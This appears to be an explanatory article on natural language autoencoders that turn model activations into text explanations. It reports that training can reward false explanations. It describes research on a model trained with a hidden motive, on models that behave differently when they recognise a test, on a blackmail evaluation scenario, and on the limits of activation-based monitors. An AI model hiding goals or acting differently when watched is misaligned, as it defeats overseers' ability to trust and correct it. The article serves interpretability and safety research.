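In one run, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every explanation, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. In another run, the summaries had a love of Carthage mixed into their descriptions. There, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The explanations had limited space, and words that don't help distinguish one activation from another waste it.

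A third run used deliberately false summaries. Another language model split the resulting explanations for 1,000 new texts into separate claims and scored how true each was.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

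By the end of training, the two NLAs differed by only 0.02 in FVE, but one made true claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Training corrected irrelevant content but almost none of the false claims. As in Kim and colleagues' case-conversion experiment, the solution the model reached depended largely on its starting point.

The ordinary run is more worrying for anyone choosing a stopping point because nobody had tampered with it. FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70 while the share of true claims fell by almost two thirds. A developer who checked the claims would have stopped at the warm start instead of training to the end on the basis of FVE.

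False text can support such good reconstruction for two likely reasons. One is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few true words, and the false claims add little information. The summaries usually end with a paragraph about the last token, which they nearly always quoted correctly even when everything else was false. Removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly matters. An NLA that learned only from final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The other reason is that the false claims, like the lawyer in Boston, vary with the text in a regular way, so the reconstructor can learn the pattern and get information from them. The deletion tests on the Opus 4.6 NLA suggest that both reasons apply to some extent.

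This experiment used a small, older model and little training data, so its results may not carry over to the strongest models. Even the ordinary Qwen NLA was much less truthful than the Opus 4.6 NLA, whose share of true claims did not fall during training. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, so choosing between the two by FVE would again have meant choosing the less truthful one.

A claim that is false about the text could still accurately describe the activation if the model had represented the text incorrectly. But such errors can't explain the difference between the two Qwen runs, because both NLAs described the same model.

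### Checking explanations against behaviour

An explanation can be checked against what the model writes next, without relying on the reconstructor's score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit, and the model then used "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house".

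This test could expose swapped meanings. If the NLA had used "mouse" as its word for rabbits, the original explanation would have predicted the wrong rhyme, and the edit would have pushed the model in the wrong direction. But the evidence covers only a few words, and the intervention worked only about half the time.

Training data can provide another check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations referred to that language well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

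Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes a test in which an automated auditor tried to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The auditor had no access to the training data. It succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

All these checks rely on facts from outside the round trip. They also need a person to decide what to look for, so they are better suited to testing a finished NLA than to scoring every checkpoint automatically.

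### Using the explanations to monitor models

Developers want to read activations partly because a model's written reasoning may leave out something important. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work with more immediate uses in safety, including monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

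Such a monitor could be useful in safety tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. According to Anthropic, NLA explanations indicated that Claude recognised the evaluation on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made test questions more realistic, and it rose when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested. They recommend using the measure to compare conditions and don't treat 26% as an estimate of how often the model recognises a test.

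The same method can miss obvious cases. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected the model's awareness of the test less often than the model openly wrote about it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

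By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
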